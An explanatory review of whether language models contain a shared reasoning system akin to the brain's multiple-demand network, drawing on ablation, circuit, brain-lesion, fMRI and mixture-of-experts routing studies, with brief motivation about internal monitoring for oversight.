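# Searching language models for a shared general-purpose reasoning system

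## What a shared reasoning system would be

A shared reasoning system is any part of a language model, or any format in which the model stores information, that reasoning in many domains causally depends on. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. A domain is a family of tasks with a common subject matter, such as formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, computer code), social reasoning (what people feel, want and believe) or physical reasoning (what floats, bounces or dissolves). Current models handle all of these, and might do so with common machinery or with a separate mechanism for each kind of problem.

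Researchers looking for a shared reasoning system have three questions to answer. Do models use the same machinery for different reasoning tasks? Can researchers find that machinery by ablation, which means disabling chosen parts of a model by replacing their activity and measuring what the model can no longer do? Would monitoring the machinery help people oversee AI systems?

Much of the existing work on monitoring a model's internals relies on probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity to detect one property, such as deception. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that probes need labeled examples. Someone therefore has to anticipate each danger and collect examples of it. A monitor on machinery that all difficult reasoning had to use might depend less on that foresight. The need for some kind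 of internal monitor is growing. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that more of a model's thinking may now take place without appearing in its written reasoning, and gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model that is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps.

The search is modeled on a network in the human brain. When people hold items in memory, switch between rules or work on an unfamiliar puzzle, much the same frontal and parietal regions become active, and they respond more to harder versions of each task. Neuroscientists call these regions the multiple-demand (MD) network. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (Assem, Glasser and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the network combines the components of a mental operation from across the brain into the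 step that the current goal requires. Damage to parts of the network is associated with significant losses in fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through new problems. A counterpart in a language model would be needed for both arithmetic and social reasoning without being specific to either.

### Where to look inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, it keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes this vector as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last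 layer, a fixed matrix can turn it into a score for every possible next token. A unit is any single number in a model's internal activity.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a query vector at the current token with key vectors at earlier tokens, and brings information forward from the tokens where they match. This is how a model can use a fact from the start of a story when it reaches a question later on.

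The feed-forward blocks, or MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), work on one position at a time. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write out the block in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, in a form equivalent to

MLP(h) = (SiLU(Gh) ⊙ Uh) D

Here h is the residual-stream vector, G, U and D are matrices the model learns in training, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. Each entry of the product in brackets is one neuron's activation. D gives each neuron one fixed vector, and the neuron adds its activation times that vector to the residual stream. The activation therefore changes the strength and sign of what the neuron adds, but not the direction.

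Some models replace the single feed-forward block in a layer with many, called experts, and add a router that sends each token to a few of them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers adopted these mixture-of-experts models largely for efficiency, because only the chosen experts have to run. The router's choices also give anyone looking for shared machinery a ready-made record of which experts handled each token.

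How much sharing a search finds depends on which part of the model it examines. *RACE* (2026), which presents a method for selecting units that function consistently, compared the top 1 percent of units for mathematics, code and ordinary text. About 26 percent of the selected attention units were shared by all three, compared with about 8.5 percent of the selected MLP neurons. Some of this overlap may reflect text processing rather than reasoning, since one of the three sets is ordinary text.

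### Four meanings of "shared"

Suppose a language model has to solve two problems. The first is to name the month that comes six months after August. The second is to read a story in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, neither able to see the other, and then say what Carla believes the cup contains. The claim that the model uses shared machinery for both could mean four different things, and evidence for one of them may be only weak evidence for the others.

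It could mean that the same units matter for both problems, so that disabling them makes the model get both the month and the cup wrong. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP, that add numbers for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 into February. Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent, while keeping them and setting every other neuron in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86 percent. This is strong evidence of reuse, but all four tasks are addition. The experiments did not include belief problems, so we don't know whether the model's answer about Carla's cup depends on any of these neurons.

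Two tasks can also use the same units without those units doing the same job in both, so finding shared units does not establish a shared function. Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, found that the MD network used overlapping resources for the same rule applied to sounds and to lines, but in patterns that did not carry over from one sense to the other. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave language models three facts about which of the points A, B and C had arrows between them. They then asked either whether a path ran from A through B to C or whether an arrow ran directly from A to C. Changing the question while keeping the facts fixed altered how the same attention heads affected one another. In the small model Falcon-H1-1.5B,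 one head's measured influence on a later head more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, while its influence on another went from −0.0145 to almost nothing. In two larger models, editing an early internal state made the same heads respond to a different fact, although the written instruction had not changed.

A stronger claim is that the two problems share a circuit, the smallest set of connected parts that carries out the computations for a task. The connections then have to match as well as the parts. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the circuit for stories like Carla's in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. As the model reads, it tags each character, object and drink by order of appearance, and it stores the tags for Carla and the cup at the word "coffee". When the model reaches the question, it places copies of those two tags at the end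 of the prompt. Attention heads match the copies to the stored originals and retrieve the tag of the right drink. The model then uses that tag to retrieve the word for the drink.

An arithmetic word problem (Carla has eight apples, Bob has six) also requires the model to fetch the right item for the right person. If the same heads did this over the same connections as in stories about beliefs, the two domains would share a circuit. Prakash and colleagues regard this "lookback" as basic to reasoning over a prompt in general, which is a reasonable conjecture, but their experiments cover only belief stories.

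Some circuits are reused across very different tasks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found three attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track the distance to a target length. The model uses them to write a ten-word sentence, end a DNA sequence and format a table. Counting down is a useful subroutine, but it is far from reasoning. Behavior alone also can't show that tasks share a circuit. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies how models reuse material from the prompt, and notes that a separate set of heads for each type of relation could have produced the same general behavior. Only interventions on the heads showed that the relation types shared a component.

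Different parts of a model could also write their results in the same form. Suppose one group of neurons works out "14" and a different group works out "coffee", but both write to the residual stream in a form that the same later parts can read. The two groups then share a representational format even though they share no neurons. Feucht and colleagues' experiments show what evidence for this can look like. The researchers took part of the model's internal state after "6+8=" and inserted it into an unrelated question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, the transplant gave the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time, so the parts that name a month or a weekday can use a sum that came from bare numbers. *Verbalizable Representations* presents evidence that Claude has a format that reaches well beyond arithmetic, and suggests that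 a model might develop one because many processes can then read an intermediate result that was written once. A search for overlapping neurons could miss such a format completely, so finding separate neurons does not rule out a common format.

The last possibility is that each domain has its own copy of the same algorithm. One set of heads might run a lookback for Carla's coffee, and another set might run one for her apples. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, found an arrangement close to this in three models that accept both text and images. They posed five kinds of problem in two forms, so that a sum such as "56 + 14" appeared either as typed text or as a picture of the text. On average, the circuits for the two forms shared only 18 percent of their components. Yet they could swap the portion that processes the question, or the portion that produces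 the answer, from one circuit to the other with little loss.

Neuroscientists draw the same distinction. Understanding a sentence requires memory retrieval and prediction, as do many other tasks, but *Similarity of Computations Across Domains Does Not Imply Shared Implementation* argues that the brain's language network performs these operations itself, without the MD network playing a core role.

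A language model would have a shared reasoning system if its reasoning in many domains depended on the same units, the same circuit or the same format. Separate copies of an algorithm would not qualify, because there would be no single thing to ablate and a monitor would have to locate every copy.

### Four tests for an MD-like system

A candidate that resembled the MD network would pass four tests. The model would use it in many domains and use it more on harder problems. Disabling it would impair reasoning broadly but leave routine abilities intact.

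The "many domains" must differ in more than topic, so a sum and Carla's cup count as two domains, but months and hours do not. It is harder to say how wide the range must be, because the MD network may not serve all human reasoning equally. Han and colleagues, who compared 46 tasks in six language models, treat it as the network for formal reasoning and assign social and physical reasoning to separate brain networks. A model part that served arithmetic, logic and code but not reasoning about beliefs would fit their account of the MD network quite well, but would still fall short of a general reasoning system.

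Difficulty also has to be varied with care. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, a brain-imaging study, found substantially stronger MD responses when people had to remember, understand or judge what they read than when they only had to press a button. But the language network handles the extra work of finding a word in memory or building a sentence's structure. For a language model, the hard and easy versions of a task should therefore differ in the reasoning they require and as little as possible in wording. For example, one could add a step to Carla's story by letting Bob watch Carla pour and then asking about Bob's belief. "More use" also needs a definition that suits a machine. Han and colleagues observe that a transformer has no real equivalent of the brain's energy use, so the sensible measures are how strongly a part responds and how much the answer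 depends on it.

The other two tests require ablation. Without the candidate, the model should fail on the month, the cup, a logic puzzle and a question about whether a stone floats. It should still write grammatical sentences and recall that Paris is the capital of France. *Task-induced brain activity in aphasic stroke patients* describes a similar pattern in humans, in whom the MD network is minimally engaged in habitual, overlearned tasks and becomes more active when a problem is new.

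The most convincing result would be a double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to part B does the reverse. Han and colleagues saw this pattern in what their models wrote. Ablating neurons important for language tasks caused grammatical errors but left the models' reasoning largely intact. Ablating neurons important for physical reasoning led the models to write wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Either finding alone would have been much weaker evidence, because the impaired task might simply have been more fragile.

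### Parts that read the input

Many parts of a model could cause broad damage when ablated even though they do no reasoning, so broad damage alone is not decisive. For example, some part of the network has to combine "six", "months", "after" and "August" into a question. Ablating it would make the model fail the month problem, the problem about Carla's cup, and the logic and physics problems. Performance may well drop most on the harder problems, because they tend to be longer. Such a part could pass every test except the one about routine abilities.

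The line between reading and reasoning is easier to see in models that accept images. When Nikankin and colleagues swapped the parts of the circuits that take in the picture or the text, performance dropped sharply, unlike in their other swaps. Disabling the parts that take in pictures would presumably ruin counting, arithmetic and spatial judgment on images. The model should still be able to solve the same problems when they are typed, which would show that the fault was in reading the images rather than in reasoning.

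A model that accepts only text can't be tested with non-text input, so the control has to come from easy tasks on the same passage. After the ablation, a researcher can ask the model to copy out the story or name the person who filled the cup. If it can do both but can no longer work out what anyone believes, the ablation probably damaged something after the reading stage. Han and colleagues' results suggest that careful targeting can separate reading from reasoning. Of their four groups of neurons, only the language group appeared in the early layers, where they think it parses the input for later reasoning. Ablating the most important language neurons lowered accuracy in the other domains by less than 0.5 percent. An ablation that removed a whole early layer would be much harder to interpret.

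## Evidence from brain scans and brain damage

Evidence for the MD network comes from brain scans, which show where activity rises as a task gets harder, and from people with brain damage, whose difficulties show which regions a task needs. The scan evidence came first. In 2000, the neuroscientists John Duncan and Adrian Owen pooled activity peaks from many imaging studies and argued that very different mental demands activate the same parts of the frontal lobe. In a 2010 review, Duncan described a wider set of frontal and parietal regions as the multiple-demand system and linked it to flexible problem solving.

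### Overlap within individual brains

Pooling brain scans from different people can make two tasks appear to share a region when they don't. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013) explain how this happens in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*. Suppose arithmetic activates one small patch in every brain, and remembering locations activates the patch next to it. The exact position of both patches varies from person to person, so a group average blurs them together and suggests a shared region that no individual has. They had already found that a widely reported overlap between language and executive processes in the frontal lobes disappeared when they examined people one at a time.

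They therefore looked for overlap within each person's brain, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Forty people did a reading task, and between 13 and 16 of them did each of six other tasks. Every task had an easy and a hard version.

| Task | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and memory | Read a sentence, then say whether a given word was in it | The same with a string of pronounceable nonwords |
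| Arithmetic | Add three numbers from 2 to 4 to a starting number | Add three numbers from 6 to 8 |
| Spatial memory | Remember four locations in a grid | Remember eight |
| Verbal memory | Remember four digit names | Remember eight |
| Digit conflict | Report the odd digit out in "100", where its position matches the correct button | Report it in "212", where its position points to the wrong button |
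| Word conflict | The same task with words such as "left" and "middle" | The same, with position and meaning in conflict |
| Color naming (Stroop) | Name the font color of a word such as "huge" | Name the font color of a word such as "blue", which is often a different color |

For each person, the researchers subtracted activity during sentences from activity during nonwords. Within 18 frontal and parietal areas, they kept the voxels (small cubes of scanned tissue) that reliably responded more to the nonwords. They then measured how these voxels responded to the other six tasks. Most of the 18 regions responded more to the hard version in at least six of the seven tasks. Results were weakest in the front of the lateral frontal lobe and in the left anterior cingulate, a region on the brain's inner surface.

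The reading task makes this result more convincing. Nonwords are harder to remember than sentences but contain less language, so the selection favored regions that respond to effort over regions that respond to meaning. Fedorenko and colleagues also ran the same procedure on the temporal poles, at the front of the temporal lobes, to check whether any large piece of cortex would show the same pattern. The procedure selected about seven voxels per region in each person. Those voxels did not respond more to nonwords in a separate scanning run, nor did difficulty affect their response in the other six tasks.

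Assem and colleagues later mapped the network more finely in 449 people. They used several types of scan to divide each person's cortex into 180 areas per hemisphere. They then looked for areas that were more active during hard working memory tasks than easy ones, during hard reasoning about shapes than easy reasoning, and during spoken arithmetic than spoken stories. Twenty-seven areas met all three criteria. Ten of these formed a core that responded most strongly, and activity in the core areas also rose and fell together while people rested.

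The brain's best candidate for a general system still has some internal specialization. Some of its areas responded relatively more to arithmetic, and others to working memory or reasoning. These preferences were modest but very stable. When Assem and colleagues compared two separate groups of 210 people, the pattern of responses across areas for any one task correlated above 0.98 between the groups, while the patterns for different tasks correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.6.

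Even scans of individual brains can't show that two tasks use the same neurons, because fMRI is far too coarse. Fedorenko and colleagues note that MD regions carry detailed information about the current task in their fine-grained activity patterns. This fits Jackson and colleagues' finding that patterns for the same rule did not carry over from sounds to lines. The scans show that the same small regions take part in many demanding tasks, but not how much the computations inside those regions have in common.

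### Assembling the steps of a task

In Duncan's account of the network, people solve complex problems as a series of simpler steps, each with its own combination of information, rule and action. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* describes the network as assembling the content of each step into a current "mental program". To find the month six months after August, for example, a person has to turn August into 8, add 6, and turn 14 into February. The relevant facts change at every step, but something has to select them and put them in the right roles each time. A network that did this would be active in almost any unfamiliar task, even if it stored little knowledge about that task.

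The account also explains goal neglect, a symptom of major frontal lobe damage in which patients understand the rules of a task but fail to follow them. On this view, they still know the rule but fail to bring it into the current step.

Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017), in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, tested a prediction of the account. If the difficulty lies in focusing on the right part of a task, extra rules should hurt performance even when they don't currently apply. Thirty-six people memorized either two or four rules, each linking a geometric cue to a target picture. In each 29-second stretch, one cue appeared and only its rule applied. People with lower fluid intelligence missed more targets when they had four rules in mind, and their MD regions responded more weakly to the pictures that mattered.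 The number of rules did not affect the response to irrelevant pictures.

This result supports the idea that the network focuses on one part of a task at a time, though the behavioral effects were small, with error rates between 1 and 4 percent. It is also an exception to the general pattern that MD regions respond more when a task is harder. The harder condition produced a weaker response, apparently because people were applying the current rule less effectively. Activity can therefore fall when a system is failing at a problem as well as when it has nothing to do.

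### Damage to the network and fluid intelligence

A region can be active during a task that doesn't need it. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, give the example of language, which studies of brain damage commonly place in the left hemisphere, though scans often show activity on both sides. Researchers therefore have to study people with lesions in the MD network to find out what it is necessary for.

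Most of this work measures fluid intelligence with puzzles that require little prior knowledge. In Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a person sees a grid of geometric figures with one missing and chooses the figure that completes it. The Cattell Culture Fair test has similar grids, and also asks people to continue a series and find the odd one out. Scores on these tests correlate with many other abilities, a pattern that psychologists summarize as a general factor.

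Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage within frontal and parietal cortex*, studied 80 patients with lesions confined to part of the cortex. Damage to each of three parts of the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence: the rear of the lateral frontal lobe, the upper inner surface of the frontal lobe, and the middle of the parietal lobe. Damage elsewhere did not. They argued that earlier work had given unclear results because it compared whole lobes, each of which contains tissue both inside and outside the network.

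One alternative explanation was that these patients had lost language, since language regions lie right beside MD regions. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, returned to the same 80 patients to separate the two. For each patient, they calculated a weighted volume of damage to the network:

W = v Σᵢ Lᵢpᵢ

Here Lᵢ is 1 if the lesion includes voxel i and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the proportion of 63 healthy people who showed an MD response in that voxel, and v is the volume of one voxel. The researchers made the same calculation for the language network, using scans of 220 people. To estimate each patient's loss, they compared current test scores with those expected from the patient's age and estimated pre-injury IQ.

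Patients with more MD damage tended to lose more fluid intelligence (r = −0.30), but language damage did not predict this loss (r = 0.04). Language damage did predict poorer verbal fluency, the ability to produce many words beginning with a given letter (r = −0.28), and MD damage did not, which makes the result a double dissociation. Still, this measure of MD damage accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in how much fluid intelligence patients lost.

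Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, found a stronger relationship in 32 patients (r = −0.53). Nine of them had also been in the 2010 study, and the correlation weakened to −0.39 without them. Duncan co-wrote all three of these studies, so results from an independent group are especially useful.

### Does the parietal part matter?

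Cipolotti and colleagues, the independent group, tested 227 patients and 165 healthy people on 12 of Raven's puzzles. Healthy people solved an average of 8.7. Patients with damage outside the frontal lobes solved 8.1, which was not significantly worse. Those with frontal damage solved 7.1, and the deficit was larger after damage on the right (6.5) than on the left (7.7). Frontal patients did as well as healthy people on the easiest puzzles but worse on the harder ones, as one would expect if they had lost something needed only for hard problems.

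The parietal results conflict with the earlier work. Among nine patients with parietal lesions in the 2010 study, the correlation between MD damage and fluid intelligence was −0.63. Cipolotti and colleagues found a correlation close to zero in 20 patients with parietal lesions. They suggest that posterior regions may be active in scans because people have to take in the puzzle, without being critical for solving it. The same ambiguity arises in a language model, where a part that is active during a problem may be used to read it or to reason about it.

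The correlation of −0.63 came from only nine patients, so the true relationship could be anything from almost none to nearly perfect. A sample of twenty is better but still small. Cipolotti and colleagues also excluded patients with neglect, a failure to notice one side of space that often follows parietal damage, which may have removed some of the people with the most serious parietal injuries. Their larger sample is a good reason to doubt the earlier parietal correlation, but it does not prove that the parietal regions are unnecessary.

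Cipolotti and colleagues' broader conclusion about the network rests on weaker comparisons. Patients with MD damage scored no worse overall than patients without it, but only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had no MD damage. The extent of the damage did not predict scores either, but they measured extent as the percentage of a lesion that fell inside the network, whereas the 2018 study measured the volume of affected tissue. By the percentage measure, a 40-cubic-centimeter lesion lying half inside the network counts as less extensive than a 2-cubic-centimeter lesion lying wholly inside it (50 percent versus 100 percent), despite destroying ten times as much MD tissue. Cipolotti and colleagues also say that their findings do not rule out the MD account.

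They also addressed a problem that affects all lesion studies. Strokes follow blood vessels, so neighboring regions tend to be damaged together, and an unimportant region can look critical because it sits beside an important one. The researchers built a network model of the brain with two layers of connections, one for how often two places were damaged together and the other for how poorly patients with that damage did on the puzzles. After separating the two, they found that poor scores were linked mainly to damage in the right middle and inferior frontal gyri and the strips of cortex on either side of the central groove, and weakly to damage in the right parietal lobe. Several of these frontal areas contain MD regions. The two groups therefore agree that frontal damage matters, and disagree mainly about whether the critical tissue forms a network that extends into the parietal lobe.

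The greater role of the right side is also uncertain. Chan, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, found a moderate loss of fluid intelligence after frontal damage (d = 0.46, or just under half a standard deviation) but no significant difference between left and right frontal damage.

### Everyday tasks

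Smith and colleagues did not find that damage to the MD network disrupts complicated everyday tasks most, although this might be expected if the network assembles the steps of complex behavior. In their Hotel task, people had nine minutes to divide equally between three sorting jobs, such as putting bills into piles by customer. Patients missed the ideal division by an average of 335 seconds, compared with 158 seconds for healthy people. Patients were also worse at judging what to do in short stories about real-life situations, and slower to switch tasks after a long run of the same one. These differences remained after adjusting for fluid intelligence, and the volume of MD damage did not significantly predict any of them.

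The study was small, though, and a larger one might have detected a real effect. MD damage correlated with poorer performance on the Hotel task and the stories at between 0.23 and 0.28, not much weaker than its link with fluid intelligence in the 80-patient study. It is more informative that patients who did badly on one everyday task did not generally do badly on the others, and that the worst-affected patients had lesions scattered across the brain. Smith and colleagues conclude that rich tasks combine so many processes that damage almost anywhere can disrupt them.

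### Where the network's generality ends

Understanding language is the clearest case of a complex ability that does not depend on the MD network. *The Domain-General Multiple Demand (MD) Network Does Not Support Core Aspects of Language...* combined data from 30 experiments with 481 people. MD regions responded more to lists of unconnected words than to sentences, even though sentences have far more structure to process. When people read or listened without an explicit task, MD regions often showed no response above baseline.

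Some kinds of reasoning may also bypass the network. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning...*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned people during inductive reasoning, which involved working out a rule from examples. For instance, participants saw the list 5, 7 become 7, 5, 7, then had to guess the transformation and test it on new lists. MD regions responded more strongly to this than to applying a rule people already knew, and more strongly to hard visual puzzles than to easy ones.

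Deductive reasoning gave a different result. An easy deduction has the form "if the drink is coffee, it is hot; it is coffee; so it is hot". A harder one has the form "if the drink is coffee, it is hot; it is not hot; so it is not coffee". People were slower and less accurate on the harder form, but their MD regions responded no more strongly to it. A separate set of frontal and parietal areas did. Making a problem harder is therefore not enough to increase the MD network's activity. But the comparison can't rule out that deduction uses the network, because subtracting activity on the easy problems would remove any activity common to both kinds.

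Kean and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that intuitive physical reasoning and social reasoning each rely on systems distinct from the MD network. Arithmetic and understanding computer code do recruit it. On this evidence, the network supports many kinds of reasoning, but not all.

In *Similarity of Computations Across Domains Does Not Imply Shared Implementation*, Fedorenko and Shain argue that the language network does its own memory retrieval and prediction. If one general circuit performed these operations wherever they were needed, activity in the brain's general-purpose (MD) network should change with the linguistic demands of a sentence, and they report that it doesn't. They conclude that the circuits that store knowledge of a language also carry out the computations on it, which may explain why the brain doesn't use its general-purpose network for everything. They attribute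 most earlier findings to the contrary to flaws in method.

The evidence for this is strong for language. Extending it to reasoning is more speculative, but Kean and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the split between induction and deduction may come from differences in content, mental operations, or both.

### What the brain predicts for a language model

If a language model had a close counterpart of the MD network, the same parts of the model would respond more to harder versions of arithmetic, coding and rule-finding problems. Disabling those parts should spare fluent writing, and might also spare much of the model's deductive, physical and social reasoning. A search that accepted only systems whose loss disrupts every kind of reasoning would exclude the MD network itself.

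Duncan's account suggests making problems harder by adding competing rules as well as extra steps. In the story about Carla's cup, a researcher could add rules about who can see whom, then ask a question that needs only one of them. If part of the model selects what matters for the current step, disabling it should hurt performance more as the number of rules grows. Researchers should also check whether the model answers correctly, since Tschentscher and colleagues' results show that a weaker brain response can accompany failure.

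Short problems would be more informative tests than long, open-ended assignments. A model that could no longer plan a trip after an ablation might have lost any of dozens of abilities. Similarly, Smith and colleagues' patients struggled with the Hotel task after very different injuries.

The brain evidence is less informative about the detailed structure of any shared machinery. Two tasks that activate overlapping regions in a scan could use the same neurons for the same job, or separate neurons packed closely together. If Fedorenko and Shain's argument carries over to models, similar operations could also run separately wherever the relevant knowledge is stored, and ablating the machinery for one domain would leave the others working. Models allow a much more precise test than strokes do, because researchers can disable chosen units, restore them, and run the same problems again.

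## Evidence from expert routing and correlated test scores

Two kinds of evidence for a shared reasoning system come from observing models without changing their internals. One is which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses for different subjects. The other is how test scores correlate across many models. If models that do well at arithmetic also do well at history, one underlying ability might serve both.

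### How a router picks experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router multiplies the residual-stream vector x by a learned matrix to get one score for each expert. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The layer then runs only the k experts with the largest weights and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here gᵢ(x) is the weight of expert i and Eᵢ(x) is its output. Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the weights for the token "August" are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Only the first two experts run, and the layer's output is 0.5 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's. The next token may go to different experts. Each layer has its own router and experts, so expert 30 in one layer has no special connection to expert 30 in the next.

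### The Standing Committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for experts that models use regardless of subject. They examined three models. OLMoE-1B-7B chooses 8 of 64 experts for each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B chooses 8 of 128, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite chooses 6 of 64 and also runs two fixed experts on every token. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, computer science and engineering, social science, the humanities, language, and business and law.

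At each layer, they recorded the router's weights at the last token of every question. They averaged these weights over all the questions in a domain, which gave each expert one number per domain. After checking that each domain's routing was reasonably distinctive, they ranked the experts within each domain and kept those in the top k for more than 80 percent of domains, or at least eight of the nine. They then dropped any expert that had both a worse average rank and a less consistent rank than another candidate. They called the remaining group the layer's Standing Committee.

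The domains shared most of their top experts. The average Jaccard overlap between two domains was about 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, two domains have an overlap of 0.78 if they share seven of their eight top experts, and 1 if they share all eight. Two sets of eight picked at random from 64 experts would typically share one, for an overlap of about 0.07.

The committees were small, with one to five experts. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts received 70.5 percent of the routing weight. In OLMoE, the committees' share never exceeded 44 percent. In OLMoE's fifth layer, the committee was a single expert with 14.5 percent of the weight, barely more than the 12.5 percent it would get if eight experts split the weight evenly. The same experts recur across subjects, but they don't dominate every layer.

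### Reasoning or question format?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the committee anchors reasoning and syntax, while other experts supply knowledge about particular subjects. But their nine domains differ in subject and hardly in form. Every MMLU question is in English and offers four options. The researchers measured routing at the last token, when the model is about to name an option. If the prompts all end with the same words, as is usual for this exam, that token is the same in every domain. Experts that help produce a letter from A to D would then rank highly for both algebra and law without contributing to the reasoning in either.

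The words that committee experts handled are also ambiguous evidence. Wang and colleagues take "which", "what", "suppose" and question marks as a sign that the committee controls reasoning, but an expert that responds to question marks may only be helping to read the question. Committee experts also handled "the", "a" and "in". Herbst, Wermter and Lee argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) that experts mostly perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. An expert like that could easily recur across subjects.

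Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on ordinary web text to check whether the committee depended on multiple-choice questions. They used 1,000 samples in ten languages, sorted into four language groups, and again found small committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They take this as evidence that the phenomenon is general, but most of the members were different. In the 14 layers they report, the web-text committees have 28 members, and only 8 of these also belong to the same layer's MMLU committee. Chance alone would produce about one match, so there is some continuity, but a general reasoning system should not change most of its members with the type of text. The web text differs from MMLU in language as well as format, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

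Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, isolated the effect of format better by comparing multiple-choice questions with free-form text on the same kind of content. For each sample, they selected the neurons inside experts that contributed most to the model's processing. Two samples in the same format shared 61 to 67 percent of their selected neurons, on average across six models, while samples in different formats shared only 35 percent. Format therefore strongly affects which parts of these models are active. Samples on different subjects also shared far fewer neurons than samples on the same subject, so two domains can use the same expert while relying on different neurons within it.

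### Disabling the most-used experts

Wang and colleagues also masked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time, which forced the router to use other experts. The model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 39 percent to between 3 and 19 percent, depending on the layer. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3 percent to between 33 and 38 percent.

This effect is large, but the masking probably also damaged something more basic than reasoning, such as the ability to produce a usable answer. In the deepest layer tested, masking left 3 percent of answers correct, 59 percent wrong and 38 percent missing. A model that could no longer reason but could still pick a letter should have got about 25 percent right by guessing among the four options. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the committee with random experts or with other frequently used ones.

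A much larger ablation in another model did less harm. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) studied Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 128 experts per layer. When they masked up to 32 of the experts most shared across different kinds of text, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, fell by only about 11 percentage points. They conclude that the shared experts are redundant. However, they appear to have masked the same expert numbers in every layer, although the same number refers to unrelated experts in different layers. They could therefore have missed many of the experts that each layer uses most, which makes the result weaker evidence against a committee than it first seems.

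Salomone and colleagues also masked groups of 16 experts that the router used especially often for mathematics, code, general questions, Arabic, Chinese or Spanish, to test whether each group served only its own domain. Only the Arabic group passed all their tests. Masking the mathematics group lowered scores by 16 points on mathematics problems and 11 points on MMLU-Pro, which they interpret as a sign of shared reasoning. The samples were small, so these drops amount to about 4 of 25 mathematics problems and 9 of 80 MMLU-Pro questions. Many MMLU-Pro questions also require mathematics, and the drop on that test could come from those questions alone.

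More generally, routing weight poorly predicts what an expert contributes. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested this in three models, including OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, in *From Observation to Intervention*. At each of 200 token positions per layer, they ranked the active experts by a routing statistic, such as average weight or frequency of use. They removed the top-ranked expert, restored it, and then removed the bottom-ranked one. If the statistic measured importance, removing the top expert should have worsened the model's next-token prediction. None of the four statistics reliably predicted this effect in any model.

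The likely reason is redundancy. Engmann and colleagues found that removing seven of the eight active experts at one position in OLMoE's early and middle layers lowered the probability of the correct next token by only about 8 percent on average. Doing the same in the last layer lowered it by about 35 percent. Wang and colleagues saw much worse damage, perhaps because they masked experts throughout the prompt rather than at a single token.

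A better test would compare masking each layer's committee with masking the same number of other heavily used experts in that layer. It would also include easy questions in the same format, such as asking the model to repeat option B. If masking the committee hurt reasoning more than masking the other experts did, but did not hurt performance on the easy questions, the committee would be a serious candidate for a shared reasoning system.

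### Experts trained to match brain networks

Developers can also build the division of labor they want into a model. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) made four copies of every layer in a small language model and trained each copy to resemble a different brain network. The "logic" expert corresponds to the MD network, and the other three correspond to the brain's networks for language, for social reasoning, and for memory and internally directed thought.

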